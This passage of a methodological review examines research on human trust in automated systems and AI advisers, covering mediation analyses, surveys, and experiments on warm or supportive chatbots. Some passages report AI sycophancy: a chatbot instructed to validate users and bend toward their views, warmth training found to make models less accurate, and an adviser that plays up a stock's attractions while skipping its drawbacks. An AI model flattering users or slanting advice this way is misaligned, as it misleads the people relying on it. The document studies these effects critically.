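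The same calculation can be done for students' success in catching the detector's errors. Among the 124 students whose detector ran on every bag, trust before the task correlated 0.23 with liking and −0.14 with catching errors, and liking correlated −0.38 with catching errors. Path a is 0.23 and path b is −0.37, so the indirect effect is −0.08 and the direct effect is −0.06. The rough interval for the indirect effect, −0.16 to −0.01, excludes zero, although the total effect of −0.14 was not significant. Reuben Baron and David Kenny's 1986 rules required a significant total effect before a researcher went further, but many researchers have since dropped that requirement.

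### Different causal orders that fit equally well

Nothing in the three correlations shows that trust comes first. Here are the results for use of the detector under three different assumptions:

| Assumed order | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust → liking → use | 0.39 × 0.58 = 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Liking → trust → use | 0.39 × 0.07 = 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
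| Trust → use → liking | 0.30 × 0.54 = 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

In the first row, liking carries most of the effect of trust. In the second, trust carries almost none of the effect of liking. In the third, liking has no effect on use, because the model assumes that students come to like the detector by using it. Each model estimates three paths from three correlations, so it reproduces the correlations exactly and the fit cannot show that the model is wrong. The same is true of the other three possible orders of the variables.

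The bootstrap test doesn't help to choose between them. A rough interval for the indirect effect in the third row is 0.06 to 0.26, so a researcher who believed that use creates liking would also find significant mediation. The third row is also the only one that matches the order in which Drzakowski took her measurements. However, liking may exist before anyone asks about it, and some students may have started to like the detector during the demonstration before the task.

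Researchers can make a model testable by leaving out a path. If trust affected use only through liking, the correlation between trust and use should be 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.24, reasonably close to the actual 0.30. But a model in which an early liking for the detector raises both trust and use also predicts 0.24, so the fit supports both models equally.

Larger models can fail to fit the data in more ways, but researchers often revise them until they fit. Drzakowski also fitted a structural equation model, which suggested that differences between people affect their use and monitoring of the detector through trust. She warned that she had modified the model after seeing the data and that the changes had exploited chance patterns, so the result needed testing on new people.

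### What a causal interpretation requires

An indirect effect is evidence of cause and effect only if nothing outside the model affects both the mediator and the outcome. A few lucky early scans, for example, could make a student both like the detector and keep using it. Among students with equal trust, liking and use correlate at about 0.56. A hidden influence would need a correlation of about 0.75 with both to explain all of that, or about 0.62 with both to cut the effect in half. Luck alone is unlikely to correlate that strongly with both, but it could combine with other influences, such as finding the X-ray images hard to read. The same condition applies to the links between trust and liking and between trust and use.

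The cause must also come before the mediator in time, and the mediator before the outcome. In the thesis, the liking ratings came last.

Finally, the questionnaires must measure the variables accurately and separately. Random error in the liking ratings makes path b look too small and makes part of the indirect effect appear as direct effect. Correcting the thesis's figures for the reliability of the two questionnaires raises the indirect effect from 0.23 to 0.27 and lowers the direct effect from 0.07 to 0.05, so random error matters little here.

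Overlap between questionnaires can distort the estimates more. Trust after the task had a coefficient of 0.39 for use and a correlation of 0.74 with liking. With these figures, the same formulas give an indirect effect of 0.53 and a direct effect of −0.14. The two questionnaires probably measured partly the same attitude, and the formulas can't sensibly divide its effect between them. That is a more likely explanation for the negative direct effect than trust making students use the detector less when liking is held constant.

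If researchers randomly assign people to a reliable or an unreliable detector, any later difference in liking must come from the detector, so path a and the total effect are causal. Path b is still a correlation because the researchers did not assign liking. Repeated measurement, which Merritt's 2011 model used, helps establish time order, but people who are generally enthusiastic about machines could still have scored high on every measure each time.

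Researchers have to change the mediator itself to establish path b. One experiment could show that a more reliable detector raises liking. A second could give everyone the same detector, raise liking by some other means, and record how often people use the detector. The second experiment is hard because a change meant to raise liking may also raise trust, as Merritt's cheerful film clips did, or may fail to raise liking, as the friendlier name in the thesis did.

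### Surveys of beliefs, affective trust and intention

Most recent models of this kind use surveys that measure all the variables at once. Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, surveyed 345 university-educated adults who had used such systems. In his model, people's beliefs about a system, such as whether it is reliable and whether it will improve their results, lead to "affective trust", which leads to an intention to rely on the system in future. The path coefficient from affective trust to intention was 0.71, and all four indirect effects were significant in a bootstrap test with 5,000 samples.

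| Belief about the system | Path to affective trust (a) | Reported indirect effect | Path b this implies | Reported direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is reliable | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| It responds promptly and helpfully | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| It takes little effort to use | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| It improves performance | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The reported figures are inconsistent. All four indirect effects share the same path from trust to intention (path b), so dividing each one by its path a, from belief to trust, should give the same figure. Instead, the results range from 0.51 to 0.74, which is too wide for rounding to explain. A regression on the correlations that Rehman reports, with all four beliefs and trust included, gives a path b of about 0.42 and indirect effects of 0.13, 0.10, 0.00 and 0.17. Ease of use no longer affects intention through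 trust, although the exact values would depend on the rest of the model.

In the 2026 study *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence*, students who felt that AI empowered them trusted it more (0.576), and those who saw it as a threat trusted it less (−0.328). Trust predicted dependence on generative AI (0.455). The two reported indirect effects match the products of these coefficients (0.576 × 0.455 = 0.262 and −0.328 × 0.455 = −0.149). This doesn't settle the causal order, because students who already depend on AI for their coursework have good reason to say that it empowers them and that they trust it.

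Even if Rehman's figures were consistent, we could learn little about feeling from them. He describes affective trust as a combined judgment in which thinking and feeling are closely related, so the model can't separate an emotional response to a system from a belief that it works. The affective trust scale also came close to measuring the outcome, intention to rely. The two scored 0.84 on an index of overlap, just under the 0.85 limit he set for treating scales as distinct. He acknowledges that a survey taken at one time limits conclusions about cause.

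### Emotions between performance, risk and trust

A study of automated driving meets more of the conditions, because the researchers controlled how well the car performed. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, 70 people watched two videos of real rides in automated vehicles, in random order. In one, the car got stuck at a construction zone, received wrong guidance from its remote support team and did not explain the problem clearly. In the other, it drove without errors. After each video, they rated 19 emotions and their trust in the car on seven-point scales. The emotions formed four groups: confidence, hostility, anxiety and loneliness.

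Trust was 1.85 points higher after the error-free ride. The researchers tested each group of emotions in a separate model:

| Emotion | Effect of the error-free ride on the emotion | Effect of the emotion on trust | Indirect effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.03 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 47% |
| Anxiety | −1.37 | −0.24 | 0.31 | 18% |
| Hostility | −1.64 | −0.13 | 0.21 | 11% |
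| Loneliness | −0.55 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1% |

Adding the shares would give about three quarters, but this would probably overstate how much of the effect emotions carry. People who felt confident probably also felt less anxious and less hostile, so the separate models count some of the same effect more than once. The figure for confidence is also uncertain, since 2.03 × 0.52 is 1.06, not 0.87.

The errors clearly changed people's emotions, although each condition used a single video and the successful ride was also quiet, spacious and faster than expected. The evidence that emotion affected trust is weaker, because people rated both at the same time, after seeing the same events. Anyone who judged the car harshly would probably have rated both low. "Confident" and "secure" are also close in meaning to trust, which may be why confidence appeared to be the strongest mediator.

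Before the videos, the researchers showed some people information that stressed the dangers of automated vehicles and showed others information that stressed their safety. This changed people's trust before the rides but had no significant effect on their emotions or trust afterward, so there was no effect of risk information for emotions to mediate. The car's errors did make the ride seem riskier. Among people who had received no information about risk, perceived risk averaged 5.40 after the ride with errors and 3.86 after the other ride. Perceived risk could therefore be a mediator too, and nobody can tell from separate models how much of the effect of anxiety is due to perceived risk.

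In *Do emotions matter in AI?*, Babiker, Almourad and colleagues (2026) tested a path model that starts with perceived risk. They gave 316 people in the United Kingdom and 323 in Arab Gulf countries four descriptions of AI systems, in which automation and the seriousness of the consequences were each low or high. Participants rated each system's risk, their emotional response to it and their trust in it. In both samples and all four scenarios, emotional response at least partly mediated the link between perceived risk and trust. In the UK sample, when automation and stakes were both low, the mediation was full, meaning that perceived risk had no significant direct effect on trust.

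The results were similar in two cultures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers varied the descriptions only between scenarios, and they tested for mediation within each scenario. They were therefore comparing people who had read the same description but judged the risk differently, which shows only a correlation, as in an ordinary survey. People who felt uneasy about a system may also have judged it riskier because of that feeling, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. This would reverse the first arrow in the model.

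The difference between full and partial mediation may reflect the size of the effects rather than the role of emotion. The links between the variables were weakest in the scenario with full mediation. Suppose emotion carries half of the effect of risk in two scenarios, and the total effect is −0.20 in the first and −0.50 in the second, which leaves direct effects of −0.10 and −0.25. With 316 people, the first direct effect would usually not be significant and the second nearly always would be, so the researchers would report full mediation in the first scenario and partial mediation in the second.

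### Following the same people over time

Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed employees in the United States three times. They separated cognitive and affective trust from calculative trust, which comes from weighing likely gains and losses. Their cross-lagged panel model predicts a person's affective trust in one survey from their cognitive trust in the previous one, controlling for their earlier affective trust. It also predicts cognitive trust from earlier affective trust, controlling for earlier cognitive trust.

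Calculative trust led to cognitive trust, which led to affective trust. McAllister expected feeling to follow belief in this way among colleagues. But affective trust also led to more cognitive trust later, and cognitive trust to more calculative trust. If belief and feeling strengthen each other, a model fitted to a single survey, with one arrow from belief to feeling, will attribute the effects in both directions to that arrow.

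Repeated surveys establish the order in which things were measured, but they do not rule out every hidden cause. For example, employees whose company trains them well on AI may score slightly higher on every kind of trust in every survey. The model controls for earlier answers, but those answers measure lasting differences between people imperfectly, so some of those differences can still appear as an effect of one kind of trust on another.

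Yamamoto and colleagues also asked about critical thinking, the outcome in these surveys that is closest to checking a system's work. Calculative trust predicted critical thinking about AI, but cognitive and affective trust did not. In the thesis, by contrast, students who liked the detector caught fewer of its errors. The survey measured how people said they thought about AI, whereas the thesis recorded what students did when the detector was wrong, and a person can believe in questioning AI and still accept its mistakes.

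### Intention, trust and observed behavior

None of these surveys and video experiments recorded anyone relying on a system. In *How to achieve human-centered automation*, Legler and Bullinger (2025) had 48 people do a manufacturing task with a large industrial robot. They varied whether the robot gave feedback, whether people were under time pressure and whether the system failed. They recorded behavior that could have put people in danger, and also measured trust, how pleasant or agitated people's feelings were during the task, and intention to use such a robot.

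Legler and Bullinger found that feedback lowered trust, although they had expected it to do the opposite. People with feedback also behaved less dangerously, and lower trust carried a significant part of that effect. Failures made people feel worse, but their feelings were not related to their trust. Among these models, this is the best evidence that trust carries an effect to behavior, but it is not evidence that feeling is part of the chain.

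The evidence against a role for feeling is limited. A study of 48 people has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.39 or larger. The researchers also measured people's emotional state, not their liking for the robot, and someone can feel tense beside a heavy machine and still like it. As in the other models, the link from trust to behavior is a correlation, so feedback may have made people more careful and less trusting for separate reasons.

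| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman | 345 | Nothing | Stated intention to rely |
| *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* | 70 | Errors in a video, information about risk | Rated trust |
| Babiker and colleagues | 639 | Scenario | Rated trust |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | US employees, surveyed three times | Nothing | Reported critical thinking |
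| Legler and Bullinger | 48 | Feedback, time pressure, failures | Observed behavior, stated intention |

The choice of outcome matters because people often do not do what they intend. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. If that ratio held for automation, the recalculated path of 0.42 from affective trust to intention in Rehman's data would become an effect of about 0.23 on behavior. This is only a rough guide, since those experiments were not about automation.

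Intention is also too general to predict some of the most important decisions. Two people may both plan to keep using a decision aid, but one rejects its advice when it looks wrong and the other accepts everything. Asking them whether they intend to rely on it will not reveal this difference. In Legler and Bullinger's experiment, people who trusted the robot more were more willing to use it and also behaved more dangerously around it. A survey of intentions would have recorded only their willingness, and a designer reading it might have concluded that more trust was better.

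Some surveys now cover use as well as intention. *A longitudinal model of continued acceptance* describes a two-wave survey of a representative sample that separately measured trust in conversational AI, intended use and actual use in each wave, along with how much enjoyment motivated people to use it. Enjoyment is close to liking, so researchers can use this design to check whether it comes before or after use. Self-reported use is still less reliable than system logs, and neither shows whether people followed bad advice.

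### Testing workload as the mediator

Workload could carry the effect of trust on performance. If trust lowers workload and lower workload improves performance, the indirect effect of trust on performance is positive. For example, if the effect of trust on workload is −0.4, about the size of the correlations in several studies, and the effect of workload on performance is −0.3, the indirect effect is −0.4 × −0.3 = 0.12.

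The indirect effect of trust on reliance through workload would probably be negative. Trusting people would feel less burdened and so have less reason to hand work to the system. In Daly's simulator, people who distrusted the system accepted more of its recommendations when they had more aircraft to direct. If the effect of workload on reliance is 0.2 and the effect of trust on workload is −0.4, the indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08. Workload would then partly hide the positive effect of trust on reliance instead of explaining it.

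The evidence for the first step is weak, since more reliable advice raised trust without significantly lowering workload in the experiment with transparent advice. A proper test would need to raise trust without changing the work. For example, researchers could give all participants the same detector but tell only half of them about its good record at another airport. Improving the detector instead might reduce the work directly, so researchers could not attribute a drop in workload to trust.

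They would also have to measure workload during the task, before the performance they want to explain. The NASA-TLX would be a reasonable choice if they analyzed frustration separately. They would need a second measure, such as how quickly people respond to sounds, because the two kinds of measure disagreed in the Tesla study.

Researchers should measure performance on a task that the machine does not do. If a detector searches bags while the person answers radio calls, only performance on the radio calls can show whether trust freed some of the person's attention. They would also need to record how often people checked the detector, because skipping checks can lower workload and improve the radio score while letting more knives through.

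To establish the second step, the researchers would also have to vary workload at random, for instance by changing the number of radio calls. Combining this with the two descriptions of the detector would also show whether workload is a moderator. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* gives some reason to expect this, since load affected some of the ways people updated their trust but not others. However, time pressure had no effect on trust in Legler and Bullinger's experiment.

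If the effect of trust on workload and the effect of workload on performance were each 0.2, such a test would need about 260 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting both. The study of army aviators, which recorded trust, use, workload and performance together, had 17 participants.

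## Experiments with AI advisers and chatbots

Researchers can change how a chatbot adviser talks without changing its advice, for instance by adding praise and emojis to the same answer. Shang and colleagues varied warmth this way, but their participants never had to act on the advice. In several newer experiments, participants made decisions.

A friendly manner can also affect how competent an adviser seems, and it can be hard to separate from the advice itself. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers instructed one chatbot to make users feel validated, to begin by agreeing with them and to move toward their view whenever they objected. That chatbot's answers will differ from a neutral chatbot's in content as well as tone.

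### Friendly wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied the style of a chatbot's answers but kept the content the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, and showed a chatbot's answer with each. The answers were correct for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!" and include emotional words, emojis and an offer to keep talking.

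Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which measured checking more directly than Merritt could in her thesis.

The researchers reported their results as changes in odds, where the odds of agreeing are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. These are the odds for people with the warm chatbot relative to people with the neutral one:

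| Outcome | Relative odds | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Answering correctly overall | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |

Only the first result was statistically significant, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance by increasing agreement with wrong answers. But the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers is nearly as large. The data fit a simpler conclusion, that warmth makes people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

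Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral, but they were not significantly less accurate, probably because each question had four options. A participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong answers. In the researchers' models, a typical participant agreed with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot about 35 percent of the time and from the warm chatbot about 53 percent of the time, while the chance of answering correctly fell only from about 15 to 12 percent. Most of the extra agreement therefore seems to have come from people who would have been wrong anyway. On a yes-or-no question, every additional agreement with a wrong answer would be an additional mistake.

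Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sources. They also agreed more with the chatbot, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Participants rated the warm chatbot as warmer (5.66 against 4.78 on a seven-point scale), but the researchers did not ask how much they liked it. The experiment therefore shows that behavior changed, but not which feeling, if any, caused the change. The researchers also controlled for people's general trust in chatbots, which they measured after the task. If warmth worked partly by raising that trust, the true effect on agreement is larger than the estimate.

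### A cheerful financial adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had people talk at length with AI advisers that had different personalities. Each participant played an investor with particular goals, such as regular dividends. The adviser first asked about those goals, then discussed four stocks in separate conversations. The participant then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared this ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

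Thirty-one participants used both an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale). Among those whose goals both advisers had understood reasonably well, emotional trust in the extroverted adviser was also higher (5.24 against 4.71). The averages suggest that this group had only 17 people. Ratings of the two advisers' competence hardly differed.

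The participants' rankings were closer to the expert's after talking to the conscientious adviser (0.26) than after talking to the extroverted one (0.12). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people may put more trust in advisers that give worse advice. The difference in rankings is weak evidence for this, and they report no significance test for it. With only four stocks to rank, individual scores vary widely by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.58 if people rank at random. The difference of 0.14 is therefore only about one standard error.

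The personalities differed in more than warmth. The extroverted adviser's instructions made it agreeable and open, but low in conscientiousness. It used more positive words than the conscientious adviser and fewer negative and uncertain ones, and the researchers saw it emphasize a stock's attractions and pass over serious drawbacks. Some participants described it as clear and assertive, and the conscientious adviser as less confident. People may have preferred the extroverted adviser because it sounded confident, not because it was friendly.

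The study's other group of 29 participants provided better evidence that people's ratings did not reflect the quality of the advice. They compared an adviser that used what it had learned about their goals with one that did not. Their rankings matched the expert's better with the adviser that used their goals (0.31 against 0.11), and the improvement was significant among those whose goals it had understood. But they rated the two advisers about equally on everything except how well each provided financial knowledge, perhaps because people who cannot judge advice rely mostly on how the adviser makes them feel.

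### An assistant that argues against experts

The financial advisers' personality changed what they said, a problem that Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) avoided in *Personalized to Persuade* by writing the arguments in advance. They told 407 adults in the United Kingdom about a fictional city, Harborview, that planned a flood barrier with automatic sensors. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

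The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the assistant, with about 100 people in each. Two versions were warm, using emojis and praising participants' questions, and two were neutral. One warm and one neutral version also explained their arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization.

In every version, 38 to 44 percent of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, which was 54 to 60 percent of those who had approved it at first. Only 9.5 percent of those who had rejected it at first switched to approval. Neither warmth nor contextualization had a detectable effect on these decisions. Every participant had an assistant, so it is unknown how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again, but such changes would probably have gone in both directions.

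The researchers measured emotional and competence-based trust with questions adapted from Komiak and Benbasat's study of shopping agents. Only competence-based trust predicted rejecting the budget after the conversation (standardized path 0.209, p = .040). Warmth and contextualization did not significantly change either kind of trust. The assistant's manner had little effect on people's decisions, and the researchers found no sign that this effect worked through trust.

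The link between competence-based trust and the decision is also less certain than it looks. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so those who sided with the assistant may have called it competent to justify their choice. The two kinds of trust also shared about 60 percent of their variance, which left the statistical model little information to separate their effects. In the analysis of confidence in the experts, emotional trust predicted a smaller shift away from the experts and competence-based trust predicted a larger one, by almost exactly the same amount. These opposite effects may reflect the overlap between the two measures.

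The assistant's manner did affect that confidence. Warmth alone and contextualization alone each made the fall in confidence about 7 points smaller (about 0.3 standard deviations) than it was with the plain assistant, which persuaded people the most. An assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. Possible explanations are that contextualized answers were about 21 words longer and that emojis may make a speaker seem less competent in a formal setting, but the researchers did not test these.

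The neutral assistant may already have seemed friendly. Participants rated its warmth at 4.49 out of 7, above the midpoint of the scale, and the neutral chatbot in the search experiment scored 4.78. Experiments that add emojis to a modern chatbot therefore test only a small increase in warmth.

Yazan and colleagues chose a problem with no correct answer so that accuracy would not influence the results. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant changed decisions, but not whether it made them worse. The assistant's warmth also could not affect its arguments, as it might in a real product. The researchers cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

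### Supportive advice when the stakes are low or high

Participants in the flood experiment faced no consequences for a bad decision. Su varied the stakes in a 2026 University of Washington thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*. Su had 227 Americans read about a woman, Anna, who asks a chatbot for help, either with a security alert from Google or with wearing a mask on the bus. In the precise version, the chatbot listed the steps to take. In the supportive version, it also acknowledged her unease, asked about her worries and offered to keep helping. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the advice in Anna's place.

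The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered cognitive trust by 0.26 points, though that difference was not quite significant (p = .079). Overall, cognitive trust predicted willingness to follow the advice, and affective trust added nothing significant once Su accounted for it. The result depended on the stakes. These are the changes in willingness that went with one more point of each kind of trust:

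| Kind of trust | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Affective trust | 0.29 | −0.06 |

The difference between the two risk levels was significant for affective trust but not for cognitive trust. People seem to go by how cared for they feel when little is at stake and by the adviser's competence when a mistake would be serious. This conflicts with the argument in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* that emotions guide people most when risk is high and time is short. However, a passenger in a self-driving car has seconds to react, while Su's participants could read the advice at their own pace.

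The low-risk and high-risk stories differed in more than risk. Anna was a college senior in the low-risk stories and in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk ones, and fewer passengers wore masks in the low-risk mask story than in the high-risk one. Either difference could have changed how people used their trust. Su randomly assigned the stories but not people's levels of trust, so affective trust may also have been correlated with something else, such as general goodwill toward chatbots, that matters more when the decision is easy.

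The supportive style did not make people more willing to follow the advice through its effects on trust. The gain in affective trust changed willingness by only 0.04 points on the seven-point scale at low risk and −0.04 at high risk. The loss of cognitive trust lowered willingness by 0.22 points at low risk and 0.04 at high risk, and only the loss at low risk was significant. Making a chatbot more caring would therefore have raised the kind of trust that affects willingness less and perhaps lowered the kind that affects it more.

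Su measured whether people intended to follow the AI's advice, not whether they did, and the cognitive trust questions come close to asking the same thing. Someone who agrees that they "could rely on this AI" for careful guidance will probably also say that they would follow its advice. The advice was sensible in every version, so the experiment can't show whether affective trust would have led people to follow bad advice.

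### A human name, face and voice

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied three features besides warmth that can make a chatbot seem human, among 1,256 people who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a man's photograph or a picture of a computer, was named either "David" or a code, and wrote either in a friendly, conversational style or like a machine. Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

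The writing style raised the humanlikeness rating by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photograph by 0.20 and the name by 0.01. None of the three significantly changed cognitive or affective trust. But people who rated the chatbot as more humanlike, whichever version they saw, trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

Reani and colleagues argue that the design works through perceived humanlikeness. The null results are compatible with this theory, because the effects on trust would have been too small to detect. If the correlations reflect cause and effect, the conversational style should have raised affective trust by 0.29 × 0.40, or about 0.12 points (0.1 standard deviations). An experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. But the null results also fit another explanation,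 that some people are inclined both to see machines as human and to trust them.

Even on the researchers' theory, a conversational style matters little for how risky the advice seems. Each point of cognitive trust lowered perceived risk by about 0.35 points, so the effect of the style through cognitive trust would be about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Affective trust did not lower perceived risk, and in some models it slightly raised it. People who found the chatbot more human also rated the investment slightly riskier overall, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' warning that humanlike design makes users feel safer.

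People who said they knew more about finance were less influenced by humanlikeness. Each additional point of humanlikeness was associated with 0.25 more points of cognitive trust among people who reported little financial knowledge and 0.18 more among those who reported a lot. This fits the affect infusion model, in which feelings have less influence on people who already have opinions to draw on. However, self-rated knowledge may partly measure confidence, and participants did not have to decide whether to invest.

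### Comparing the effects on feeling and on decisions

| Experiment | What varied | Feeling or trust | Following the advice | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, web search | Warmth | Chatbot seemed warmer; liking not measured | More agreement with wrong answers | No significant change |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Personality | More emotional trust in a subgroup | Not measured separately | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
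| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Warmth and contextualization | No significant change in trust | No detectable change | No correct answer |
| Su | Supportive or precise style | More affective trust | Stated intention only | Not measured |
| Reani and colleagues | Photo, name and style | No significant change in trust | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the web search and flood experiments varied warmth, kept the content constant and recorded decisions. Their results differ, possibly by chance. Warmth raised people's underlying tendency to follow the adviser by about 0.2 standard deviations in the search experiment (plausible range 0.02 to 0.4). In the flood experiment, warmth without contextualization changed it by −0.1 standard deviations (−0.4 to 0.2). The ranges overlap, so a small positive effect or one close to zero would fit both experiments.

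The difference could also be real. Participants in the search experiment got a fact they could not easily judge, whereas those in the flood experiment got arguments they could weigh for themselves. A friendly tone might persuade someone who is unsure about a fact. Similarly, Merritt found that liking for the weapon detector predicted its use best on the most difficult images. Researchers could test this explanation by having a warm or a neutral chatbot answer questions that range from easy to very hard.

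The length of use could also matter. The longest of these experiments, the financial advice sessions, lasted about an hour, and the flood experiment took a median of 12 minutes. McAllister thought that affective trust between colleagues develops only after one has proved reliable to the other. If the same holds for chatbots, adding a few emojis to a first conversation is a poor test of how a friendly chatbot affects someone who uses it every day for a year.

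### Advisers that share a person's reasons

A person can also feel close to an adviser because it seems to care about the same things. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation. Three AI advisers responded to each one. For someone who put friendship above achievement, the advisers might say:

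| Adviser | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It will help your reputation |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself |

When people chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40 percent of the time, the one that shared only their decision 29 percent of the time and the one that shared both 31 percent of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it appeals to what they care about.

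The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it. Someone who values friendship over achievement may still want to stay home that evening. Some people who seemed to choose an adviser that disagreed with them may therefore have chosen the one that agreed.

The preference also disappeared when people considered giving the advisers a job, such as responding to a hostile comment or screening job applicants, with none of the three reliably more popular than the others. People could also refuse all three, and did so in 12 percent of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both covered the same six tasks. People often felt enough affinity for an adviser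 to ask its opinion but not enough to let it act. Komiak and Benbasat's shoppers also treated taking suggestions differently from handing over a decision.

Nobody in this experiment used an adviser for the later tasks, and the researchers measured neither liking nor trust. The results show which adviser people would pick, and when they would pick none, but not whether they would follow its advice when that advice was wrong.

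### Answering before seeing the advice

If an adviser's manner can influence people before they have thought about a problem, making them answer first might protect them by giving them their own view to compare with the advice. Earlier experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that having people answer first reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, and lowered their trust in the AI.

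Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, did not find this protection. They had 300 people imagine working in a university's student support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, using the students' grades, family background and tuition payments. A simulated AI also predicted each student's outcome and was right about 11 of them. People working alone in a pilot test were right about 70 percent of the time, so copying the AI was not obviously better or worse than ignoring it. In half of the conditions, people made a decision before seeing the AI's prediction and then decided again. In the other half, they saw the prediction immediately. Some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

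People who answered first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions. Those who made a mistake and then saw the AI make the same one may have felt confirmed and stopped thinking about it. The result may also depend on the cases, because everyone saw the same 15 students and the AI was wrong about only four of them, so one or two unusual students could have had a large influence. A different set of errors might have produced the benefit that earlier researchers found.

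Answering first did not directly change people's reported trust in the AI. Explanations increased reported trust only among people who answered first, so designers can't assume that an explanation that builds trust in one procedure will do so in another. Reported trust and reliance were only weakly correlated, as in the picture-classification experiment by Schrills and colleagues.

Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, like the flood experiment, also had people answer before seeing the AI's advice. If answering first changes how readily people accept wrong advice, as it did in Spillner and colleagues' study, the rates of overreliance in these experiments may not apply to people who see the question and the AI's answer together, as users of the warm chatbot did in the search experiment.
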